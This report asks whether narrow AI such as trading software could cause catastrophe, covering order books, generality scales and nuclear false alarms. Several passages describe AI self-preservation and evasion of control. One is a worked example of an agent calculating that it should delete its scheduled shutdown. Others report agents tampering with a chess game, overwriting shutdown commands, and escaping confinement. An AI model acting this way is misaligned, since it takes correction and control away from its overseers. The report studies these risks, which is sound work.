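# Why narrow AI has not caused a catastrophe, and whether automated trading is an exception

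## Narrow AI, catastrophe and how electronic markets work

Narrow artificial intelligence is software that performs one task, or a small family of tasks, and cannot act competently outside them. Examples include chess programs, spam filters and the programs that buy and sell shares on electronic exchanges, though people dispute whether the simplest trading programs count as AI. Companies and governments have run narrow systems for decades. Some of their failures have killed people or cost a great deal of money, but none has caused harm on the scale of a civilisation. One explanation is that such harm requires generality, the ability to act across many domains and work around obstacles. Automated trading is the most cited counterexample because fast, fairly simple programs have repeatedly disrupted whole markets, most famously in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged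 and mostly recovered the same afternoon.

Whether automated trading is a counterexample depends a good deal on what "narrow" and "catastrophe" mean, and on how an exchange turns orders into prices.

### Narrow and general AI

Chess programs are the standard example of narrow AI. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, could do nothing but play chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) add in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car with a chessboard in front of its camera could not produce a valid move. General AI, by contrast, can learn, plan and act across most domains. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires it to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores systems on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities, so a system with a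 perfect score on one and zero on the rest gets 10 per cent.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems' skill separately from their breadth. It classes the chess engine Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, as narrow, but gives both its top grade for performance, meaning better than every human. It classes the ChatGPT of 2023 as general, but gives it the lowest grade above zero, roughly level with an unskilled person.

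Their grid has only two columns for breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat breadth as a matter of degree instead, on a scale that starts at G.0 for no ability at all:

- G.1 is mastery of one task, with no transfer even to closely related ones. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, sits here.
- G.2 is mastery of a set of related tasks. A Waymo self-driving car qualifies, since driving is a bundle of them.
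- G.3 covers several domains that call on different cognitive abilities. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Claude 3.5 Sonnet here, a language model from 2024, when it has tools such as control of a web browser.
- G.4 covers the majority of human cognitive domains, and G.5 all of them.

Stockfish and AlphaFold belong with AlphaGo at G.1. An execution algorithm, which sells a large block of shares in small pieces over a day, also belongs there because it cannot judge whether selling is a good idea or do anything outside the exchange. A language-model agent of late 2026 can write software, read company filings and operate a browser in one job. That puts it at G.3 at least, and there is a fair case for G.4.

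The scale is less precise than its numbering makes it look. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that generality has as many dimensions as there are kinds of goal and environment, and that nobody has a non-arbitrary way to weight them into a single figure. So it is probably pointless to ask whether a self-driving car is more general than AlphaFold. But they also accept that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrow compared with humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". The gap between a trading program and a person is about as large.

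Breadth also differs from power. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel separately score "efficacy", which combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. The Waymo car is less general than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but scores higher on efficacy because it moves through real traffic. Even so, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think highly specialised systems are "unlikely to generate systemic effects across multiple sectors". Trading programs are the obvious test of that claim.

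### What counts as a catastrophe

Writers on risk use the word for losses that differ in size by a factor of ten thousand or more.

The strictest usage of "catastrophe" concerns the survival of civilisation. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. That would include a permanent collapse of civilisation but not a terrible decade. Ord has in mind a single decisive event, but Kasirzadeh thinks lesser disruptions could also gradually wear down society's ability to recover until a further shock causes a collapse. On this view, a financial failure could contribute to a catastrophe even if no crash could end a civilisation by itself.

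A looser standard comes from *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 essay collection edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic. According to the book's page at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, an event that killed 10 million people or cost 10 trillion dollars would count as a global catastrophe, even if some region of the world escaped unscathed. An event that killed 10,000 people or cost 10 billion dollars, such as a major earthquake, would not. The editors set no threshold between these figures, which differ by a factor of a thousand. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) gives a figure of a trillion dollars for the 2010 crash, which falls within that range. But this was a fall in the market value of shares, most of which was recovered within the hour, and it is doubtful that it is "economic loss" in the sense the editors intended.

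California's Senate Bill 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, sets the lowest of the three thresholds. Its text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that an AI model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The dollar threshold is a tenth of the sum that Bostrom and Cirkovic's page gives as too small to count.

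But the statute is much narrower than one would expect from its numbers. It covers only "frontier" models, which are general in design and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escape the control of its developer or user. An ordinary trading program meets neither condition, however much money it loses.

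This report mainly uses the strictest definition of catastrophe, which is lasting collapse or extinction. If the statute's billion-dollar figure were applied without the rest of the statute, one afternoon of heavy trading losses could count as a catastrophe, but only because the definition had been loosened.

### The order book

An electronic exchange keeps an order book for each stock, which lists all outstanding offers to buy and sell in order of price. Traders add to the book by placing limit orders, which specify a price and wait to be matched. A market order specifies only a quantity and trades immediately against the best offers on the other side. The best bid is the highest price that any waiting buyer offers, the best ask is the lowest price that any waiting seller will accept, and the spread is the gap between them. Among orders at the same price, the oldest trades first.

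Suppose the best ask for a share is $100.10 and the first two columns below show the buyers' side of the book. Someone then sends a market order to sell 1,500 shares.

| Bid price | Shares buyers want | Shares the sell order takes |
|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | 300 | 300 |
| $99.90 | 200 | 200 |
| $99.70 | 400 | 400 |
| $99.00 | 500 | 500 |
| $95.00 | 600 | 100 |

The order sells 300 shares at $100.00, which exhausts the demand at that price, then sells at successively lower prices until it is complete. The seller receives an average of $99.24 a share, but the last trade takes place at $95.00, so the market price has fallen 5 per cent and the spread has widened from ten cents to $5.10. The sale of the last 100 shares causes $4 of the $5 fall. The price fell because there were few buyers between $99 and $95, not because anything about the company had changed.

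In a fuller order book, the same process barely changes the price. In an example from *On Simulation of Various Effects in Consolidated Order Book* (2014), a market order for 70 units buys 68 at 150,005 and the other two at 150,010.

The difference between the two cases is liquidity, or how much traders can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) describes limit orders as supplying liquidity and market orders as using it up. Much of the supply comes from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell. A market maker who buys at $100.00 and sells at $100.10 earns ten cents a share, and does well as long as the price stays roughly the same. When the price is falling, the shares a market maker has just bought are worth less, so it is safer to cancel the offers to buy.

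Cancelled bids can make the price fall as far as heavy selling does. Suppose market makers had placed the bids at $99.90, $99.70 and $99.00, and then withdrew them all. A sell order for 400 shares would use up the 300 bid for at $100.00 and then trade at $95.00, the next bid left. The price would fall by the same 5 per cent, on an order little more than a quarter of the size. A book that looks deep in the morning may therefore offer little protection in the afternoon if the traders behind its bids all cancel at the same sign of trouble.

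Leverage, which means investing with borrowed money, adds a second way for a fall in prices to grow. Suppose an investor holds 1,000 shares at $100, bought with $20,000 of her own money and $80,000 from a broker who requires her stake to stay at or above 20 per cent of the position. If the price falls to $95, the shares are worth $95,000 and she still owes $80,000, so her stake is $15,000. A 5 per cent fall in the price has cost her a quarter of her money. Her stake is now under 16 per cent of the position, so the broker makes a margin call, a demand that she add cash at once or have the position sold. She can meet it by adding $4,000 or selling about 211 shares.

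If she sells, the first order has already left buyers at $95.00 wanting only 500 more shares. Three investors in her position would fill that demand, and the next trade would take place at whatever lower price another buyer was offering, which would set off margin calls for investors who had borrowed less. This is a feedback loop, in which falling prices cause selling and the selling makes prices fall further. Systemic risk is the risk that such a failure spreads from one part of the financial system to others, for instance through lenders who are not repaid, until the system stops working.

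All of this can happen without computers, because human traders can also exhaust an order book, pull their bids and face margin calls. Software changes how fast it happens and how many participants react in the same way at the same moment.

### The families of trading software

EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically sets some feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. According to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, the definition covers trading even when a human trader approves each order before it goes out, but excludes programs that only route orders or alert a trader to an opportunity. ESMA adds that professional trading without algorithms is now an exception. Trading algorithms range from a few lines of arithmetic to language models.

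The simplest family is fixed-rule execution. A pension fund that wants to sell a million shares faces the problem in the table above on a larger scale, so it uses a program that splits the order into small pieces and sells them over several hours, in the hope that new buyers will arrive in between. One common rule spreads the pieces evenly over time. Another sells more when trading is heavier, so that the fund's average price ends up close to the day's volume-weighted average. Neither rule depends on a forecast of the share's price. Staff of the SEC (2014), the US securities regulator, stress that these algorithms are not high-frequency trading, although people often confuse the two.

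High-frequency trading is a large subset of algorithmic trading in which programs hold positions for seconds or less and make a small profit on each of many trades. Much of it is market making, in which a program posts a bid and an ask and revises or cancels both many times a second as the order book changes. Other programs try to anticipate large orders and trade ahead of them. The advantage of high-frequency programs is mostly speed, and their logic may be hardly more complex than that of an execution algorithm.

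Statistical models learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. They fit patterns in past data to forecast quantities such as next week's return or how much a price will swing. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, describes this as a move from automating rules to automating predictions, and notes that people usually remained responsible for deciding what to do with the forecast.

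With reinforcement learning, the program makes more of that decision itself. It tries out actions, receives a numerical reward such as trading profit, and adjusts itself to increase that reward. Its designers choose the reward but not the strategy. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) applies the method to the pension fund's problem, in which the program must learn when to wait in the book with a limit order and when to pay for an immediate sale. Such a program may find tactics that nobody wrote down, but it is as narrow as the fixed rule it replaces, because it still does one job on one kind of market.

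Only the newest family, language-model agents, falls outside the narrow end of the scale. An agent can read news and company filings, call on forecasting models, draft a trade with reasons for it and, where its operators permit, send the order. Gong calls this the automation of the whole workflow. Firms often run agents alongside older kinds of software. For example, an agent may propose a trade that a statistical model has scored, and a fixed-rule algorithm then carries it out. Gong found that, as of April 2026, most financial agents worked within preset limits and humans were responsible for exceptional cases. Gong expected supervised assistants to remain the usual arrangement in the near term.

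## The case that narrow systems lack the generality for civilisation-scale harm

Trading programs, apart from language-model agents, do one job in one kind of market. Several writers on AI risk treat that narrowness as a safeguard in itself because, in their view, a program that can only trade, or only play chess, could not bring down a civilisation however badly it failed.

### The argument in premises

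In its strongest form the argument has five premises:

1. Harm on the scale of a civilisation must reach many systems that normally fail separately, including food, power, health care, armed force and government.
2. The harm must also persist while people try to stop it and repair the damage.
3. A narrow system acts in one domain, and neither its actions nor its model of the world extend any further.
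4. It therefore cannot foresee a correction that comes from outside the domain, plan around it or resist it.
5. A failure can spread beyond the domain only through connections that people have made and can cut.

If all five are true, a narrow system's worst failure can affect only its domain and whatever people have connected to it.

Reach and persistence matter because many things have to go wrong before a civilisation falls. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break the path into steps. An AI system starts a hazardous process, the process has serious effects in the real world, the effects spread on a large scale, people fail to stop them, and a catastrophe follows. For the outcome to be permanent, recovery must also fail. Each step needs its own evidence, so proof that a system can cause serious disruption is not proof that the disruption would spread or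 last. Narrow systems have managed the early steps. According to the generality argument, they fail at the later ones because a spreading failure meets different defences in each new system, and a program that models only one system cannot find a way past the defences of the others.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer describes leading a team at RAND, an American research institute, that looked for ways an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or climate change. Launching all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, and a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000. A combination of pathogens, or a few hundred megatons of the most powerful greenhouse gases, might come close to killing everyone. Vermeer concludes that none of these scenarios could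 happen by accident. A trading program has none of the four things he says an AI would need: the objective of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to carry on without people.

This supports the argument well if "catastrophe" means extinction, but less well if the word also covers lasting collapse, which the RAND team deliberately excluded as too mild. A war that used every warhead would not meet RAND's test for extinction, but it would still destroy most of what people mean by civilisation, and it could happen without anyone intending that result.

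The argument depends most on the premise about resisting correction. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the best reason for it. When a plane crashes or a nuclear plant melts down, the damage is passive. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it up, as a power-seeking AI agent would work against people trying to contain it. Carlsmith accepts that systems which do not seek power could do a lot of harm. But they can do only as much harm as their existing power allows, and they will not defend that power when people intervene, so it is much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem in time.

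Carlsmith therefore concentrates on systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as hacking or military strategy; they make and carry out plans using a model of the world; and they have "strategic awareness", meaning that the model includes what they could gain by holding power over people. AlphaGo plans in a limited sense, but its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith does not require human-level ability at everything, so a system could probably qualify despite some large gaps in its skills. But it seems unlikely to qualify without a good deal of knowledge about people and institutions, which would already make it far from narrow.

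Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A trading program can be highly autonomous and better than any human at its task, but it lacks generality. Aguirre also ties narrowness to predictability. People can't predict which move a top chess program will make, only that it will be a chess move. With a general system, even the kind of action is uncertain. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes both Carlsmith's and Aguirre's accounts in its review of how people might lose control of AI.

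### Yampolskiy's contrast and Alexander's reply

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker point out that a person can learn to sort mail by watching someone do it, while Deep Blue cannot. From a list of past failures they conclude that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X. Joke-writing software will sometimes not be funny, and a Mars rover will misjudge the ground and drive into a crater. This rule also implies a limit on the harm, since failing at X is about the worst that such a system can do.

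Yampolskiy and Spellchecker liken the failures of narrow AI to failures of cybersecurity, in which people lose money or privacy, or occasionally a life, and then get another chance. People might not get another chance after the first serious failure of a superintelligent general system. Cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, whereas the safety measures around a superintelligence would have to work every time, which Yampolskiy and Spellchecker think is impossible. *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2018) repeats the contrast almost unchanged.

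The comparison varies both breadth and ability. Superintelligence is broader than a chess program and also far more capable than people. The ChatGPT of 2023 was broad but mediocre, and its mistakes were no more catastrophic than a spam filter's. So the comparison supports the claim that breadth and high ability are dangerous together, but it is weaker evidence that breadth alone is dangerous. It is also doubtful that "moderate" describes every narrow failure on the list, which includes a false alarm of nuclear attack in 1983.

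In his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander answers "Maybe" to the claim that existing AIs are too limited to worry about. He granted that AlphaGo had nothing like human flexibility and that no AI could pass a first-grade reading test. But he thought the apparent safety "might be illusory", because surveyed researchers expected human-level AI as early as 2040 on average, and because progress can be abrupt. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who gave it a large handicap. By September 2015, no program had still beaten a professional in a fair game. Six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one.

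Alexander did not dispute that limited systems are safe because they are limited, but he argued that the limits were temporary. That is a reason to worry about future AI, not about chess programs. He has turned out to be right about the timing, or even too cautious. An editor's note on the FAQ reports that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, could write computer programs and poetry and outscored 89 per cent of people on the SAT, the American college entrance test.

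### A chess engine and an agent face the off switch

The simplest way for people to correct a system from outside its domain is to switch it off. A chess engine and a general agent respond to this very differently, even if both aim to win at chess.

At each turn, a typical chess engine generates the legal moves, looks ahead through the possible replies, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best score. Every position it searches consists of pieces on squares. If the operator is about to close the program, no position represents that event and no legal move can prevent it, so the engine's scores and choice of move stay the same. A faster computer would not change this, because even a billion times as many positions would all be chess positions.

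A general agent might be given the goal of winning as many games as possible by morning, along with access to the computer it runs on. It reads a message that the operator has scheduled a shutdown for midnight. It expects to win 40 games by midnight, or 100 if it runs until morning. Deleting the scheduled shutdown would take as long as one game, and the agent estimates a 90% chance that it would work.

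| Option | Expected wins |
|---|---|
| Keep playing until midnight | 40 |
| Try to delete the shutdown | 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 39 = 93 |

An agent that only maximises expected wins will try to prevent its own shutdown, even if nobody has given it a goal of surviving, because it can win more games if it stays on.

Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and would try to break into other machines unless its designers took special care. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that people still argued vehemently against the idea. Responsible Intelligent Systems objects in *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space in which people defined it, so no amount of computing power would lead the program to look for a way to win outside the game.

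The two sides seem to be describing different machines. The objection is right about the chess engine above, and Omohundro is right about a robot whose model of the world includes an off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that dangerous behaviour comes from the structure of goal-directed planning, not from the content of the goal. If so, a harmless goal like winning at chess does not make a system safe, and the engine is safe because the world it searches is small.

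*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a review that is generally sceptical of research on AI "scheming", describes a test in which language-model agents played against Stockfish, a narrow chess engine. The agents occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially after being told that they could not win by normal play. Stockfish has no move for tampering with the game and no way to represent an opponent who does. The review also describes models that received a shutdown instruction halfway through a set of maths problems. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when the experimenters had explicitly told them not to.

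Generality makes it possible for an agent to resist shutdown, but whether it does depends on its goals and training. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that is unsure what its human operator wants, and proposes that it should treat a press of the off switch as evidence about that. In the example above, the agent might infer from the midnight shutdown that the operator places no value on games played after midnight. The extra 60 wins would then be worth nothing, and the agent would have no reason to delete the shutdown.

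### A domain that everything else depends on

The argument is sound for any harm that needs a planner. A chess engine or execution algorithm will not cause a disaster that can happen only when something hides its intentions, recruits helpers and changes tactics as people respond.

The argument that a narrow system can harm only its own domain and whatever people have connected to it is much less reassuring when most other domains depend on that one. A program that balances an electricity grid is narrow by any definition. If it failed badly enough, water pumps, hospitals, refrigeration and card payments would fail too, even if the program had no model of any of them. The argument would still be strictly true, but what people had connected to the grid would include most of the economy.

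Harm can also persist without a planner. Nuclear contamination, Carlsmith's example of passive damage, can last for decades. A failure can outlast the response to it because it moves faster than people do, because people's reactions keep it going, or because the repair depends on what has broken. For example, many power stations need electricity from the grid to start up, which makes a total blackout harder to end than a partial one.

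Sienicki and Sienicki accept a version of this point. They think that fairly limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions, and that shared infrastructure can make otherwise separate failures happen together. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes a path to catastrophe in which people deliberately put AI in charge of critical systems and then lose control of those systems. The paper focuses on highly capable models, but its case studies concern control systems in which AI is one component.

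A person could also supply the planning. Someone who wanted to make a pathogen would have the intent that a protein-design model lacks, as well as the knowledge of laboratories, suppliers and police. Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that this harm still requires generality, which the human provides. That answers the objection, but it doesn't make the protein model any safer to publish.

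So whether narrow systems are too limited to cause civilisation-scale harm is an empirical question that depends on how much else would stop if a given domain failed. Finance is an obvious candidate for wide disruption, since nearly every other activity relies on payments and credit.

### What the clean record proves

People often support the argument with history. Narrow AI has been in use for decades without causing a catastrophe, as one would expect if narrowness made catastrophe impossible.

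The absence of a catastrophe fits other explanations as well as it fits a lack of generality, so it cannot favour one over the others. Companies and governments may have given narrow systems little authority over anything vital. Safeguards may have stopped failures that would otherwise have grown. A few decades may be too short for a rare event to occur. Or the world may have been lucky, as the history of near-misses suggests. Luck is especially hard to rule out for the worst outcomes, because nobody would survive an extinction to record it.

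The record does limit how large the risk can be, but not by much. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is the same in every year, call it p, and that the years are independent. The chance of n clean years in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this equal to 5 per cent and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

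When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives an upper bound with 95 per cent confidence.

A count of catastrophes caused by automated trading could start in 1987, when many people blamed computerised selling for that October's crash, or in 2010, the year of the flash crash. Neither event was a catastrophe in the sense used here, so the count is zero from either date.

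| Count starts | Clean years to 2026 | Upper bound by rule of three | Exact upper bound | Chance of a catastrophe within ten years at the exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 39 | 7.7% a year | 7.4% a year | 54% |
| 2010 | 16 | 18.8% a year | 17.1% a year | 85% |

These are upper bounds, not estimates, and the true risk is almost certainly far below them. But the longer record alone cannot rule out a better-than-even chance of catastrophe in the next decade. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand per year would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

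The upper bound on the world's annual risk is 7.7 per cent whether we count years or firm-years. If 1,000 firms have each run trading programs for 39 years without a catastrophe, those 39,000 firm-years give a bound of under 0.01 per cent per firm each year, but multiplying by 1,000 firms brings it back to 7.7 per cent. The calculation also assumes constant risk, which is doubtful because the trading programs of 1987 were slower, simpler and fewer than those of 2026. This is the main reason to prefer the shorter count, even though it gives a weaker result.

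### Why the largest past loss is a poor guide

We might learn more from the size of past failures than from their number. If the worst failure so far fell far short of a catastrophe, the next one might too.

That inference works for quantities such as height. Someone who has measured 1,000 adults has a good idea of how tall the tallest of the next 1,000 will be, and any new record will probably exceed the old one by only centimetres. The inference works badly for heavy-tailed quantities, such as losses from earthquakes, wars and financial crises, in which very large values are rare but much more common than the ordinary values would suggest.

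Suppose 20 failures have occurred and the worst cost $10 billion. Suppose also that the chance of a loss larger than x is proportional to 1/x, so that a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely. If all the failures come from the same distribution, the next one has a 1 in 21 chance of setting a new record. If it sets a record, it has a 1 in 10 chance of costing more than $100 billion and a 1 in 100 chance of costing more than $1 trillion. Each new failure therefore has a 1 in 210 chance of costing more than $100 billion, although none of the first 20 came close to that size. The average past loss is also a poor guide, because with a tail this heavy it never stabilises. Occasionally a single loss exceeds all the earlier ones combined.

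Losses always have an upper limit, since a market crash cannot destroy more wealth than exists. The generality argument amounts to a claim that, for narrow systems, this limit is below the level of a catastrophe. Past losses cannot confirm this, because they might easily all have fallen below the proposed limit even if the true limit were higher.

Defenders of the argument can accept all these calculations, because their case rests on how narrow systems work rather than on their safety record. An engineer who understood how a chess engine selects its moves could have said on the day it first ran that it would never raise an army, and 39 years without harm would add very little to that evidence. Narrow systems are also easy to inspect in this way. On the podcast The Great Simplification in September 2026, Yampolskiy gave the example of a tool that books flights. Its designers know in advance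 what could go wrong, such as booking a departure after the date the traveller needs to arrive, and can test for it. He doubts that anyone could do the same for a system capable of new physics.

I find no such inspection possible for the connections, however.

An engineer can read a trading program's code, but the code does not show how banks, investors and other programs will respond to its orders. Knowing how a narrow program works therefore supports the premises about what it can do by itself, but whether people can disconnect it before the damage spreads has to be established for each system.

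### The proposal to build only narrow systems

If generality is what makes AI dangerous, an obvious policy is to build only narrow systems. Yampolskiy has moved towards this position over a decade. In 2016 he and Spellchecker thought domain-specific AI could deliver most of the conceivable benefits, but that a ban on general AI could never work. In the University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe* (2025), he called for a pause on superintelligent general AI until developers could show it was safe. By September 2026 he was saying on The Great Simplification that a pause was not enough and that the ban had to be permanent. Developers would choose particular problems and train one model for each. He gave the example of a model that only folds proteins, which a human scientist would use to look for cures.

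Aguirre's proposal is similar but looser. Governments would track the computing power used for AI and set hard caps for both training and running models. Developers who combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability for any harm, while makers of more limited systems would get some legal protection. The strictest safety requirements would apply to the most capable systems. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. But his "Tool AI" can include general-purpose models, provided people keep guaranteed control over them. He would let developers give up autonomy instead of generality, an option that Yampolskiy's rule of one model per problem would not allow.

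The main objection is that nobody could make a ban hold. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes AI development as a race that no single player can stop, so the whole world would have to agree to a ban even though each country and company would gain from breaking it. Yampolskiy answers that the leaders of the United States and China have a selfish reason to agree, because they would themselves lose power to a superintelligence. That would be persuasive if they shared his certainty that nobody can control such a system, but a leader who saw a fair chance of controlling it might still prefer to race. Vermeer objects instead that people care a great deal about the benefits of AI and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe.

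A rule that allowed only narrow AI would still permit the grid controller, the protein model and almost all existing trading software, so it would do nothing about failures in a domain that everything else depends on.

The leading AI systems of 2026 are general. In the September interview, Yampolskiy described an incident in which thousands of OpenAI's agents had worked together over four months to get round their constraints and break out of confinement. No chess engine or execution algorithm could have done this, so decades without a catastrophe from such programs are little evidence about the newer systems. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, considers the record of intelligent species for comparison, with the caveat that humans may differ in kind from superhuman AI. The record of general AI is only four years long, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. With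 no catastrophe in that time, the exact upper bound on the annual probability of one is 53 per cent.

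## The case that authority and connections matter more than generality

The main rival to the generality argument attributes the danger to a system's authority, meaning the actions that take effect without anyone's approval, and its connections, meaning the machines and people that act on its output. It focuses on what people let a system control rather than on what the system can do. For example, the same few lines of code could run a kettle or a reactor's cooling pumps, but an error would be much more dangerous in the reactor.

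In 2014, when Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were warning about superintelligent machines, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t a Threat–Yet* that they had a point but that the threat was decades away. He added that people were already handing a great deal of power to automated systems, and that a machine need not be superintelligent to do a lot of damage "if it is sufficiently empowered" (quoted by the security site OODA Loop). His examples were stock market flash crashes and driverless cars. A bug as small as one that ruins a shopping list can cause a crash if it is in a car's software.

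Marcus was talking about accidents well short of the end of civilisation. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger define a catastrophe as human extinction or the end of civilisation, and sort several dozen scenarios by the AI's level of ability and by who or what is responsible. Even their lowest level, the narrow AI of the late 2010s, includes scenarios such as an accident in critical infrastructure. The scenarios at that level are listed under headings such as human error, human malice and human risk-taking, while the columns for the AI's own errors and goals are empty, as we would expect if the authority argument is right.

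Their most detailed narrow AI scenario is a computer virus that includes some AI. It could threaten the whole world if it reached hardware everywhere, or just a few machines with global effects, such as nuclear weapon controls. They concede that a virus confined to one domain would not cause extinction, and that people might switch off the most vulnerable systems in time. But they also expect power, transport and food production to become so dependent on computers that switching them off would leave people without food, heating or medicine.

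The virus is a doubtful example of narrow AI, though, because it models the outside world, adapts to many kinds of hardware and writes emails that trick people into installing it. It is closer to a language-model agent than to a chess engine. Nuclear warning systems support the case better because their parts were simple.

### False alarms of nuclear attack

In 1979 the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) used satellites and radars to watch for Soviet missiles. The satellites detected the heat of a launch, and the radars tracked the missile itself. NORAD's computers passed the results to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. When something looked odd, officers at the command posts held a telephone conference. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980),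 gives the number of conferences at each level from January 1979 to June 1980.

| Type of conference | Number |
|---|---|
| Routine, on events that were not threatening | 3,703 |
| On a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment, with more senior officers | 4 |
| Missile attack, with the president | 0 |

One of the four threat assessments took place on 9 November 1979. Software that simulated a Soviet attack had got from a test onto the live warning displays, and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that nobody could later reproduce the failure. Ten fighters and the president's flying command post took off, though the president was not on board. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews also went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles,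 and leaders decided against retaliation.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. Staff telephoned NORAD, where nobody had seen a launch. The duty controller still sent the bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's display also began to show a submarine attack. Hart and Goldwater found that within minutes every command post had concluded the data were false. The satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different attacks.

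The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. On 6 June NORAD reproduced the fault by running the same equipment again, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

On 3 June, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. This is a smaller detail than the chip, but more worrying. The aircraft took off because the conference had started a procedure and people were still following the checklist.

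One of these alarms reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. He was woken by a call reporting 250 Soviet missiles, and a second call raised the number to 2,200. He was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, based on a memoir by Robert Gates, who had heard the story from Brzezinski. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely because it fits the hour of the call, and because the fault that day turned zeros into twos, which could explain the figure of 2,200.

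Official views of the danger differ. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war, and that "we are not controlled by" the computers. However, *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditor, GAO, describes false messages that "nearly caused an international crisis", and four years later GAO testified to Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators are probably right that many human decisions still lay between a started engine and a launched weapon. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the Archive summarises, points out that the same alarm could have had worse results if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

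The next serious alarm did come at a tense time. On 26 September 1983, three weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. RFE/RL reports that Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had orders to pass such a warning up the chain of command. He judged it false, though accounts differ on whether he told his superiors anything. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* explains that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. A technical analysis on armscontrol.ru suggests that the sun had lined up with the satellite and the American missile fields, so that clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite. The designers had chosen the satellite's shallow viewing angle to reduce unwanted sunlight.

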